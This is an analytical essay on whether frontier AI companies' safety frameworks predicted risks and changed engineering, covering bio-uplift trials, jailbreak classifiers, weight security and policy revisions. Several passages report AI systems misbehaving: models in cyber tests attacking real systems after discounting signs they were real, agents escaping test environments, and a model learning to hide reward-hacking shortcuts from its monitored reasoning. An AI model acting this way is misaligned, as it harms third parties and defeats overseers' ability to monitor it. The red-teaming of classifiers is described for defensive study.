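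Anthropic had also run a more realistic trial with Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, and its *Risk Report* (2026) gives the results. Participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use the internet, and another had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The internet group scored 25% and the Claude group 63%, about 2.5 times as high. Anthropic's threshold for requiring ASL-3 safeguards was 2.8 times. But the 63% had a margin of error of 13 points, so the true ratio could have been anywhere from about 2 to 3, above or below the threshold. Every participant made critical errors.

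Anthropic activated ASL-3 anyway. It still couldn't say how much danger the model posed, because it didn't know how skilled an attacker would be, experts disagreed about how much hands-on skill matters, and it had tested only stand-ins for the dangerous tasks. Results from later models didn't help much, because once one model has passed a test, a pass by a better model adds little information. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, scored 0.91 on a virology task where the threshold was 0.8, and beat the human baseline on all four tasks from a standard set of biology tests.

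The prediction that failed here was that testers could measure the ability.

### What the laboratory trial found

Anthropic looked for better evidence by supporting what it called "an extensive wet-lab trial", in which people do real laboratory work. Anthropic didn't name the trial, but it was probably the one that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic helped found, was one of the funders.

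The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Participants received a list of goals, but no instructions on how to reach them and no help from staff. The three main tasks were to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus. Together, these tasks resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence.

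Four people in the AI group completed all three tasks, compared with five in the internet group. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people, including 30 "superforecasters" with a strong record of accurate predictions, to predict these figures. Most of the 77 expected AI to help far more than it did, and the virologists among them were furthest off.

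| | Completed all three tasks, internet only | Completed all three tasks, internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast of the whole group | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The AI group did show some signs of an advantage. Of that group, 69% grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the others, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher success rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups said YouTube had helped them more than any single AI model.

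So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they got, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. It is therefore good evidence against a very large benefit to novices in mid-2025, but weak evidence against a modest one. The trial could also have understated what a determined attacker would get from the models, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain.

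These results make it less likely that Opus 4 was as dangerous as its test scores suggested. The AI group could use models from the Opus 4 series, which had raised scores on written plans 2.5-fold, but few of its members could complete the laboratory work with that help. Some experts still think the danger was real. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that assessments put too much weight on hands-on skill. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb.

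The trial could not answer the question for newer models, because four of them came out while it was running. When the results appeared in February 2026, Anthropic was already selling Opus 4.6. METR suggests running such trials about twice a year to check the results of the quick tests. This one cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and METR thinks skilled staff are harder to find than money.

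### The same alarm at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Two months after Anthropic activated ASL-3, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and operate a computer, as "High" for biology. OpenAI said this was a precaution and that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. In August 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached its early warning level for help with such weapons, but did not conclude that the model had reached the critical level.

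Three companies with separate tests became worried within about three months of each other. This suggests that the thresholds detected a real change in the models, though the companies use similar kinds of tests and could all have made the same mistake. Google DeepMind's design suits this sort of evidence best, because it lets a company report an early warning and investigate further without deciding whether the model is dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI each had only one threshold to apply, and each chose to act as if its model had crossed it.

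Anthropic has a separate threshold for new kinds of weapons worse than any in the past. In February, its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) applied this threshold to AI that could "significantly help" capable teams make such weapons. The company revised the threshold in May, and under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) the AI must be able to "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, so that a well-resourced team no longer needs to recruit one of the few hundred people in the world with the right skills.

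Anthropic made the change to track the threat better, and the word "help" was certainly vague. But according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic acknowledges in its August 2026 Risk Report that its models may give significant uplift to relevant attackers, yet concludes that they fall short of the new threshold. They may well have met the old one. The threshold is hard to score as a prediction because Anthropic redrew it as its models approached it.

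### A safety margin that nobody could measure

The first version of Anthropic's policy included a margin so that dangerous abilities wouldn't take the company by surprise. The margin was measured in "effective compute", which combines the computing power behind a model with improvements in algorithms. Anthropic's tests were meant to flag a model while it still needed six times as much effective compute to reach a dangerous ability, and the company would test again whenever effective compute had grown fourfold. A model that narrowly passed could then grow fourfold before its next test and still need 1.5 times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous ability.

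In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it hadn't designed its tests in one domain to establish this sixfold margin, and that it had no technique for predicting one with confidence. It had relied on observation and "rough predictions". It thought this posed minimal risk because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. Some of the tests had also left out basic ways of improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step, so the models may have been closer to the thresholds than they looked. Anthropic then replaced the margin with informal estimates of how further progress would affect the results.

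Anthropic wrongly assumed that it could work out how much warning it would get. No disaster followed, but the policy's margin of warning was meant to make occasional testing safe.

Another early threshold turned out to be too cautious. The original policy called for stronger safeguards, known as ASL-3, once a model could copy itself and keep going without human help. By 2024, Anthropic no longer thought this ability, at the level first specified, was dangerous enough to need them. A model that reached that level would now lead only to more testing and faster preparation.

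### Ruling out an automated researcher

In 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of its entry-level researchers. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have to identify how the model might pursue its own goals and explain what the company had done about that danger.

By February 2026, the tests could barely rule out that a model was equivalent to an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.6 scored 0.613 on one set of small research tasks, and the designer of the tests had judged that only a score below 0.6 would rule out equivalence. The model also scored close to the maximum on most of another set. Anthropic then asked 16 of its technical staff whether, with three months of improvements to the surrounding tools, the model would more likely than not be able to replace an entry-level researcher. All of them thought it would not.

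Their reasons were more informative than the score. They said Opus 4.6 couldn't manage a vague, week-long task by itself and didn't know enough about the organisation to set priorities. But their estimates of how much it increased their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%. Anthropic concluded that the model hadn't crossed the threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

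Measurement had failed again, but Anthropic had prepared for it. When it released the previous model, Opus 4.5, it had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every clearly more capable model, whether or not it thought the model had crossed the threshold. Its decision about Opus 4.6 therefore mattered less. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced this threshold with one for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress.

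### The danger missing from Anthropic's main policy

Cyberattacks were never a formal category in Anthropic's policy. In version 2, the company listed cyber operations as an ability it would investigate, promised to test for it, and said it would consider releasing models with that ability in stages, but it set no threshold and required no particular safeguards. Version 3.0 dropped the entry.

Within two months, Anthropic withheld its best model from general release because of cyber risk. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) explains that Claude Mythos Preview was so good at finding and exploiting serious software flaws that Anthropic limited it to selected defenders. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software (Anthropic,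 2026). The next model, Mythos 5, was also available by invitation only. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary, the public version, Fable 5, has the same weights but filters that block more requests.

The failed prediction here was about where the danger would appear. Anthropic kept a model from most customers even though its Responsible Scaling Policy had no cyber threshold, and that was probably a bigger sacrifice than adding the filters the biology threshold led to. Even version 3.4, from July 2026, has no cyber row in its table. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the August Risk Report has three threat models, and cyberattacks aren't one of them.

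Anthropic has a partial defence. Its Responsible Scaling Policy covers only the most extreme disasters, and the company may have thought that cyberattacks would be serious but not that bad. It also had a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which includes tiers for assessing a model's cyber abilities, so it had not ignored the danger. But someone who read only the Responsible Scaling Policy would not have guessed which danger would be the first to delay a release.

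### When the tests did the damage

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company's website in four runs, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

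Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 test runs and reported three such incidents. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked in a follow-up letter whether the company could now confirm that there were no others. The larger search of 481 million transcripts brought the total to four.

All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner, so The Next Web treats them more as one supplier problem than as four separate model failures. In its own assessment, Anthropic also faulted the models for discounting evidence that their surroundings were real and carrying on recklessly. Either way, better isolation would have prevented the damage.

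The incidents exposed a gap in the usual practice of testing a model, discovering what it can do and then adding safeguards. Testers often remove a model's safeguards to find out what it can do, so a capable model may be least restrained during the test. A threshold that takes effect after the test can't prevent harm during it. The failed prediction was that a company would notice a dangerous ability before the model could do harm with it.

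Other companies had similar incidents. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August 2026 and The Indian Express in September. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems, according to a Reuters report in December.

### Whether OpenAI's cyber threshold did better

OpenAI had a cyber threshold from the start. A model reaches High if, for example, it can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. In February 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as its first High model for cybersecurity, as Claw Times reported. About seven months later, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical.

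OpenAI therefore correctly predicted where the danger would arise, and its framework let the public follow the risk as it grew. Anthropic's main policy offered nothing similar, and the company put its tiers for cyber risk in its Frontier Compliance Framework instead.

However, OpenAI's threshold does not seem to have produced adequate safeguards. The company's agents still broke into outside systems, since classifying a model as High does nothing to isolate a test network. OpenAI also announced that it would change the framework just before Astra reached the highest level, which suggests that the existing plan for Critical models wasn't good enough. Google and Meta had cyber thresholds as well, and their models caused the same kind of trouble. OpenAI has the better record of identifying the danger, but there is little reason to think that its threshold made it safer than Anthropic in this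 area.

### Precautions that came before proof

The thresholds' best result is that companies added safeguards against biological weapons before anyone had proved they were necessary. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards a month before the laboratory trial began and nine months before its results appeared. If it had waited for proof, it would still have been waiting in 2026, when its models were far more capable. Good filters take months to build, so companies should have them working before a study finds they need them. METR drew the same lesson from the trial.

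The trial's results don't make this precaution a mistake, since a safeguard that imposes a fairly small burden can be worth having even if the alarm was false. But a threshold can lead to sensible precautions without predicting anything correctly. Nobody has shown that the models above the biology threshold in 2025 were much more dangerous than the ones below it.

Companies were also right that people would try to misuse their models in this way. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) includes biological misuse among the activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The news outlet WDBO reports that some users attempted research that could have led to biological weapons, and that someone asked Claude to help make a virus more harmful. Anthropic can't count the attempts it didn't detect.

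Anthropic ran 133 million chats with contractors without its bioweapon filters, The Next Web reported in its account of the August Risk Report. No known harm resulted, and contractors are presumably less likely than the general public to include a terrorist. Anthropic had correctly decided that it needed the filters and had built them, but it failed to apply them to these chats. The lapse had nothing to do with whether the threshold was in the right place or the filters were good enough.

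## Whether the documents have changed engineering decisions

Even if Anthropic's biology threshold was a poor guide to danger, it may have led the company to build something it would otherwise have skipped. Judging whether it did requires knowing what the framework called for, what the company did and when, what resources that took, and what would probably have happened without the framework. The last is always a guess, though the evidence for it is stronger in some cases than in others.

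The evidence that a framework changed an engineering decision is strong if the company took a specific and burdensome step that the framework called for, and records from the time link the step to the framework. It is suggestive if the framework would explain the step but something else might too. It is weak if the company would probably have taken the step anyway.

### What ASL-3 required

Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that, under the company's policy in May 2025, a model needed ASL-3 safeguards if it had crossed the biology threshold or if the company had not yet determined that it was far enough below it. The second condition applied to Claude Opus 4, because Anthropic couldn't tell whether the model had crossed the threshold.

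ASL-3 set standards for deployment and security. For deployment, Anthropic had to make the model "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" its knowledge of weapons. That meant mapping the likely threats, building several layers of defence, having people try to break those defences, fixing weaknesses quickly and monitoring the results. Anthropic also needed rules for trusted customers and equal protection wherever partner companies hosted the model. For security, it had to protect the model's weights from most would-be thieves.

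Anthropic published its plans for the ASL-3 safeguards in October 2024, and its researchers described a working filter in January 2025. The next model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, didn't need ASL-3. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after that release to put the safeguards on its next most advanced model whether or not it had shown that they were necessary. It wanted to have them ready before it needed them and to start finding their flaws. Opus 4 launched with them in May 2025.

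### How the classifiers work and what they cost

The main safeguard is a set of classifiers, additional language models that check whether a conversation is dangerous. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains how Anthropic trained the first ones.

Staff begin with a plain-language list of what the model may and may not help with. For example, it may not help someone acquire restricted chemicals for weapons, but it may explain high-school chemistry. A language model without safety training then writes example requests and answers for every category. Software translates and rephrases these examples and disguises them with known jailbreaks, so that the classifiers learn to recognise a dangerous topic in many forms. The harmless examples teach the classifiers not to block chemistry homework questions.

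One classifier checks the user's request, and another checks the answer as the main model generates it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the second classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a set limit, the system stops the answer.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten forbidden questions. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, no participant got the prototype to answer all ten with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype also refused far too many harmless requests to be useful in a product.

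The researchers then built a more practical version. In automated tests, it blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. It also raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 3,800 extra refusals per million requests. Presumably almost all of these affected people with no interest in weapons. The computing cost of running the model rose by 23.7%. These are substantial drawbacks for a company that sells access to its model, and few customers would have asked for the feature.

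Human attackers did better in a later public challenge, which used another early version. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four answered all eight. They averaged about 50 hours each, according to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025).

### The safeguards report of May 2025

Karnofsky helped write this report, which was meant to show that Anthropic had met its own deployment standard. The company first had to define "robust", and it settled on identifying the most likely ways a person could use AI to get such a weapon and putting significant obstacles in the way. Anthropic acknowledged that a stricter reader might expect it to guard against unlikely methods too, or to stop the likely ones every time. It rejected those readings because it considered the burden out of proportion to the benefit. When Anthropic wrote the standard,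 almost anyone could find a working jailbreak, and it understood the standard's aim as ending that.

The argument concerns an attacker who needs answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months, and so needs a jailbreak that works on most questions without making the model's answers much worse. Anthropic considered seven ways to get this kind of help, including finding a jailbreak online, buying one, abusing a trusted customer's exemption and stealing the weights. It expected a highly effective public jailbreak to be available on one day in every five to ten, or less often. At one day in five, attackers would have one for 73 days a year. That is less protection than "robust" suggests, though the days without one would interrupt anyone who needed months of steady help.

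That estimate depends on quick repairs. In one experiment, staff took known attacks, had a language model write many variations on them, and retrained a classifier on the results. This cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, although deploying one could take days. The retrained classifier also blocked more harmless material. On one set of advanced biology questions, false alarms rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

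Anthropic disclosed several weaknesses. Much of the human testing involved earlier classifiers, while the deployed ones were smaller and tuned to refuse less often. Protection was weaker against an attacker who needed only a little help. At first, the deployed classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the standard also concerned chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Anthropic relied on outside firms as well as the many departments whose work Karnofsky described. HackerOne, which organises rewards for finding security flaws, helped run a bounty that paid up to $26,000 for a jailbreak, and contractors watched public forums and black markets for other jailbreaks.

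### What Anthropic would have done without the policy

Three pieces of evidence connect the classifiers to the policy. Sharma and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that they had done the work as part of Anthropic's commitments under the policy. That was four months before the release and a year before the company had to defend the policy's record. The October 2024 plan is older still. Karnofsky says that researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because the policy put pressure on them to resist jailbreaks.

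The best evidence may come from comparing Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released at the same time. Anthropic faced the same critics, competitors and governments with both models, but it applied the ASL-3 safeguards only to Opus 4, because Sonnet 4 had shown more modest gains on the biology tests. So the assessment seems to have determined which model got the filters. A company without a policy might also have put an expensive filter on its more dangerous model first, but it would have needed some other reason to accept the expense.

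Without the policy, Anthropic would probably have launched Opus 4 with trained refusals, which public jailbreaks could defeat, and perhaps a lighter filter. It might have added stronger safeguards later, once a competitor had them or an attack embarrassed the company. OpenAI announced safeguards for a similar danger two months after the launch, so the policy may have brought Anthropic's forward by only months. The Opus 4 launch is still strong evidence that a framework changed what a company built and when, and it is the best case on record.

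It is less clear whether the change was worth the effort, and Karnofsky himself is "pretty uncertain" about it. In the laboratory trial, unfiltered mid-2025 models gave novices little measurable help, so the first year of filtering may have prevented very little harm. But newer models may be more dangerous, and Anthropic already had a system in use for them.

That system also now takes much less compute to run. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that attackers could exploit the system because one classifier checked only the question and the other only the answer. The researchers replaced the pair with a classifier that checks both together. This was safer but took about 50% more compute, so they added a lightweight first check on all traffic and sent only suspicious conversations to the larger classifier. In the final design, the first check reuses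 calculations the main model has already made while writing its answer, so it adds almost no compute.

The finished system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for the 2025 version. It cost less than a fortieth as much to run as the expensive single classifier, which implies it cost about 1/27 as much as the original pair. Testers attacked it for more than 1,700 hours without finding a jailbreak that got all eight target answers in full detail. Experts had beaten an intermediate version, but only with great effort and automated tools.

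### The security work

Anthropic adopted more than 100 new security controls for ASL-3. Many were standard at other careful companies, such as requiring a second person's approval before anyone can access the model's weights. The most unusual was a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Weights are very large files, so a slow connection gives the company time to notice a theft. In a made-up example, a thief who had already broken in could copy a million-megabyte model in under three hours at 100 megabytes a second, but would need more than eleven days at one megabyte a second.

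In May 2025 these limits were preliminary, and Anthropic said it expected to get the rates low enough over time. But to restrict the flow of data, staff first had to find out what was leaving the network and why. Anthropic says this work made it better at detecting and responding to intrusions. It didn't publish how much time its engineers lost because of the limits.

In the security standard, Anthropic also expected 5% to 10% of its employees to work on security. It reported 5.2%, including people in "security-adjacent" roles. The company might have reached that share without a target, so the figure is weak evidence that the target changed staffing decisions.

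Karnofsky is certain that the policy increased the effort on outbound limits, and he considers them a fairly good bet. But he thinks Anthropic probably met the easier reading of the security standard without them. That reading excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats covered, as the text did after a revision shortly before the launch. If so, staff built the limits because the policy had made preventing weight theft a priority, even though its wording may not have required them. Ordinary security practice wouldn't have led to the limits, which supports the claim that the policy caused this work, but the evidence is only suggestive because it comes mainly from the company.

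His worry that this priority drew attention away from ordinary security fits Anthropic's decision in May 2026 to delay a more ambitious project in favour of small improvements. The company aims to finish most of these by July 2027, reasoning that security is only as good as its weakest link. However, a company growing this quickly might have fallen behind on routine fixes anyway.

### Whether Roadmap goals caused the work

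The automated system for finding jailbreaks looks like a good example of a public goal having an effect. Anthropic set the goal in February 2026, and by October the system had matched or beaten the best entries from bounties that ran between April 20 and September 11.

But the work began before Anthropic set the goal. Sharma and colleagues had already used a language model to invent attacks when they trained the first classifiers. In May 2025, nine months before the Roadmap, Anthropic listed automated attacks among the improvements it had started to make. Anthropic also wrote in the original goal that it had "a technical path in mind". The company was paying for bounties and needed to test each new classifier, so it had good reasons to automate the work even without a public promise.

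The goal may have affected how ambitious the system became and how staff measured it. Anthropic had promised to beat the combined efforts of hundreds of people and to write a report comparing the two. A team without that promise could have stopped once its tool was useful. There is suggestive evidence that the goal raised the standard for the system, but only weak evidence that it led Anthropic to build the system.

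The security research projects are a better candidate, because they had no obvious commercial benefit. In one of the two, engineers built a prototype that checks whether an output came from a particular set of weights, which would reveal if an attacker had secretly altered the model. As part of this work, the company began digitally signing all the text its models produce internally. The signatures have already exposed one rare, harmless fault.

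In the other project, engineers built a small copy of Anthropic's systems under extreme security to find out how much the security would slow people down. In May 2026, they doubted that networks cut off from the internet would be practical within one to two years. By October, Anthropic planned to run models in isolated environments in the near future. Its plans therefore changed during work that the Roadmap had called for. This suggests, but doesn't show, that the Roadmap caused the change, because a security team might have proposed the same projects itself, and nobody outside the company can see whether it already had.

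The data-retention goal required only a report, but the report seems to have had consequences. Many customers pay for assurance that Anthropic keeps none of their data, and misuse is harder to detect without that data. Anthropic says it based a major project to change retention for certain future models partly on its analysis. Another completed goal, a set of proposals for policymakers, didn't involve engineering.

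### Safeguards and limited releases at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's closest equivalent to activating ASL-3 came in July 2025. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the company treated the agent as High for biology and chemistry and activated the safeguards that its Preparedness Framework attaches to that level. The framework let OpenAI apply the category, and therefore the safeguards, under uncertainty.

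OpenAI might have added these protections anyway. Anthropic had just done so, and releasing a web-browsing agent with visibly weaker protection would have invited criticism. No published account describes OpenAI's decision from the inside, as Karnofsky's does for Anthropic's. The case still suggests that OpenAI's framework influenced the decision, and better testimony could strengthen that evidence.

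Google's most visible restriction came in autumn 2026. On September 30, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced a model for coding, office work and cyber defence. Google initially gave only vetted cybersecurity experts access, to keep hackers from misusing the model, according to *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (Hürriyet Daily News). Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes the scheme, which gives early access to trusted partners who defend against cyberattacks, such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services. Kanchwala (2026), in *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*, reported that paying developers and subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan would get access next, but that Google had set no date for a general launch.

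The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model against the thresholds that Google's framework sets for cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control. It also covers attempts to break the safeguards and testing by outsiders, so Google's staff did the work that the framework calls for.

It is harder to show that this work led to the restriction, so the Argon case is weak evidence that a framework changed a decision. Anthropic had limited Claude Mythos Preview in much the same way, for the same reason, although its main policy had no cyber threshold. Google was also voluntarily giving the US government early access to Argon, which suggests that it was considering more than its own rules. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) write in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that Google applies safeguards before a model reaches a threshold, as a normal part of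 development. Many of the safeguards would therefore be there whatever the assessment found.

Google's October 2026 account of Argon includes a different kind of engineering decision, which concerns the reasoning that models often write out before they answer. Staff can read this reasoning for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that accidentally penalised a model for taking shortcuts it mentioned in its reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so it had partly learned to stop mentioning them. Google cites this as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

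This decision probably matters more for safety than many formal procedures, because it keeps a source of warning intact. But an engineer could have made it without a framework, after seeing the results of that one experiment. Good safety decisions at a company with a framework aren't necessarily due to the framework.

Outsiders have little evidence for judging whether Google's framework has changed its engineering decisions. An independent analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the latest version's stricter security standard but calls its new governance section "thin". It adds that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

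### Releases that came before their safety documents

If a company treats its framework as a condition for release, it should finish the assessment before customers get the model. Several companies failed to show that they had done this.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report, although it had promised at the Seoul summit a year earlier to be open about its models' abilities and its risk assessments (Fortune, 2025). Google replied that it had tested the model before release. In April it published a model card, which an expert on AI governance criticised as meagre, Fortune reported. In May, when people had been using the preview for more than a month, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) still said that a detailed technical report would come only after the model family became generally available.

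OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and said it didn't plan to publish a technical report. It had advertised the model as more capable than GPT-4o. Safety tests of GPT-4o had found some risks below the level that would block a release, but nobody outside OpenAI could check whether GPT-4.1 exceeded that level. OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework the same week, and the new version commits it to publishing results for the deployments it decides are major.

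xAI's *Grok 4 model card* (2025) bears the date August 20, about six weeks after the model's launch in July. In it, xAI describes safeguards against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber weapons. Customers had been using Grok 4 all that time without a public account of how well those safeguards worked.

These cases are strong evidence that the companies didn't make publication a condition for release, but weak evidence about what happened internally. An outsider can't tell whether a company finished its tests, argued about them and published late because nobody had time to edit the report, or skipped the argument and wrote the report afterwards.

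Google's later record is better. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, a separate assessment against the company's framework, came out in November 2025, and Argon's much longer report appeared within weeks of the first limited release. But Google had already had a framework for ten months when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a report, so something else must have changed in between. The most likely explanations are public criticism and the new laws. By the time Argon was released, California required a report with every new frontier model.

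### Why the cause is hard to establish

Most of the testimony comes from Anthropic, which is proud of its policy. Karnofsky is a valuable witness because he criticises parts of the policy, but he also helped design it and led its rewrite. Outsiders can confirm some of what Anthropic did. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the company gave American and British government testers direct access to its classifiers' scores. Those testers can judge whether the classifiers work, but they can't know why Anthropic built them.

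The leading companies were also under similar pressures. In 2025 they had the same concern that their models could help with a biological attack, and each would have faced lawsuits and public anger if its model had done so. Anthropic notes that some competitors have since built classifiers like its own, and counts this as a success for its policy. Those competitors may have copied Anthropic, or they may have seen the same danger and chosen the same solution independently.

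Similar behaviour by rivals doesn't show that frameworks are useless. OpenAI had a framework too, so its safeguards are evidence only that a company didn't need Anthropic's particular wording to adopt them. The ideal comparison would be a leading company with no framework, but by the end of 2025 almost none were left.

The details of a case matter more than the fact that a safeguard exists, as a rough calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a company with an effective framework has a 90% chance of adding biology filters, and one with an ineffective framework has a 60% chance because of outside pressure. Someone who starts out 50% confident that a company's framework is effective should move only to 60% on learning that it has filters. But suppose the company added them before its rivals, at high cost, for a model it hadn't shown to be dangerous. If an effective framework would lead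 to that 50% of the time and an ineffective one 10% of the time, the same person should move from 50% to 83%. This second case fits Anthropic in May 2025 much better than it fits any company that followed.

Another test is to remove a rule and see whether the behaviour stops. Anthropic did something like this in February 2026, when it dropped its general pledge to pause. It kept the classifiers and said in its Roadmap that its protections would remain at least as rigorous. But by then Cunningham and colleagues had already made the classifiers cheap to run, and customers rarely noticed them. A framework may therefore matter most while a safeguard is still expensive and unpopular, and much less once engineers have made it easy to keep. The safeguards Anthropic has yet to build, such as protection against the best-resourced states, are still expensive, and its policy no longer commits it to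 pausing if they are late.

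## What the published revisions show

Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times since September 2023. Over roughly the same period, OpenAI has replaced its framework once and Google DeepMind has issued three revisions. A revision can reflect something the company learned, correct a misplaced threshold, or loosen a rule shortly before it would have become burdensome. Companies present nearly all their changes as improvements, so readers have to tell these cases apart themselves.

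### How to read a revision

Readers can most easily check whether a change requires more or less of the company. Some changes do both, for example by making a threshold harder to reach in one respect and easier in another.

The timing of a revision matters because a company has more to gain from loosening a rule that is about to apply. But honest corrections also tend to come late, because staff often discover what is wrong with a rule only when they first try to follow it. A change made just before a deadline therefore doesn't show bad faith by itself.

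A company's stated reason for revising a rule is more convincing if it refers to something the company didn't know when it wrote the rule. If the same reason was available a year earlier, it may justify the change, but it doesn't explain why the company made the change when it did.

Finally, a reader can check whether a company replaced a safeguard it removed. The replacement may do the same job better, or it may be useful but serve a different purpose. A published report, for instance, can help outsiders judge a risk, but it doesn't prevent theft.

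Anthropic says it will try not to make a goal in its Frontier Safety Roadmap less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve" it. That would be a sensible standard for any rule, but the word "simply" weakens it considerably, because a company that can't reach a goal can usually find a second reason to change it.

### The self-review of 2024

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its compliance with the first version of its policy and reported four shortcomings. It had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It had also replaced its tasks for testing whether models could work autonomously, although on one reading of the policy it should have amended the text first. The other two shortcomings were the weak testing methods and the abandoned safety margin. Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk.

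On the same day, Anthropic released version 2.0, which doubled the interval between tests to six months. Extending a deadline just after missing it looks bad, and a three-day delay hardly justifies another three months. Anthropic explained that the short interval had pushed its teams to test often rather than thoroughly, and that the extra days had produced better tests.

This explanation is believable because it draws on a year of experience and because Anthropic kept a second trigger, which still required a full assessment whenever a model's effective compute had grown fourfold. The longer interval therefore mattered mostly for models that had improved through additional training or better tools, and it doesn't seem to have spared the company any expensive safeguard. Nobody outside Anthropic would have known about the three days if the company hadn't disclosed them.

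Another change in version 2.0 made the policy stricter in practice, although it looked like a loosening. The first version had relied on tests that Anthropic specified in advance and its board approved. Anthropic's best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one, so the company replaced them with a requirement to make the case that a model was far enough below each threshold. This made the rule vaguer and removed a check by the board, but it also meant that uncertainty counted against releasing a model without stronger safeguards. Claude Opus 4 launched with ASL-3 protections in 2025 for that reason, and might not have done so under a rule that required proof of danger.

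### Two changes before the first ASL-3 model

In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the tests for each safety level before it developed models at the level below. It had a model at the third level two months later, and the commitment would have required it to have tests for the fourth by then. Anthropic explained that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat groups, so it would reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

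The same revision, version 2.1, added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes and split the one for AI research in two, so Anthropic did partly define the next level, but it never defined the safeguards for it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) ends its entry for state weapons programmes with a plan to describe the required protections "in a future update". The next update, version 3.0, removed the level.

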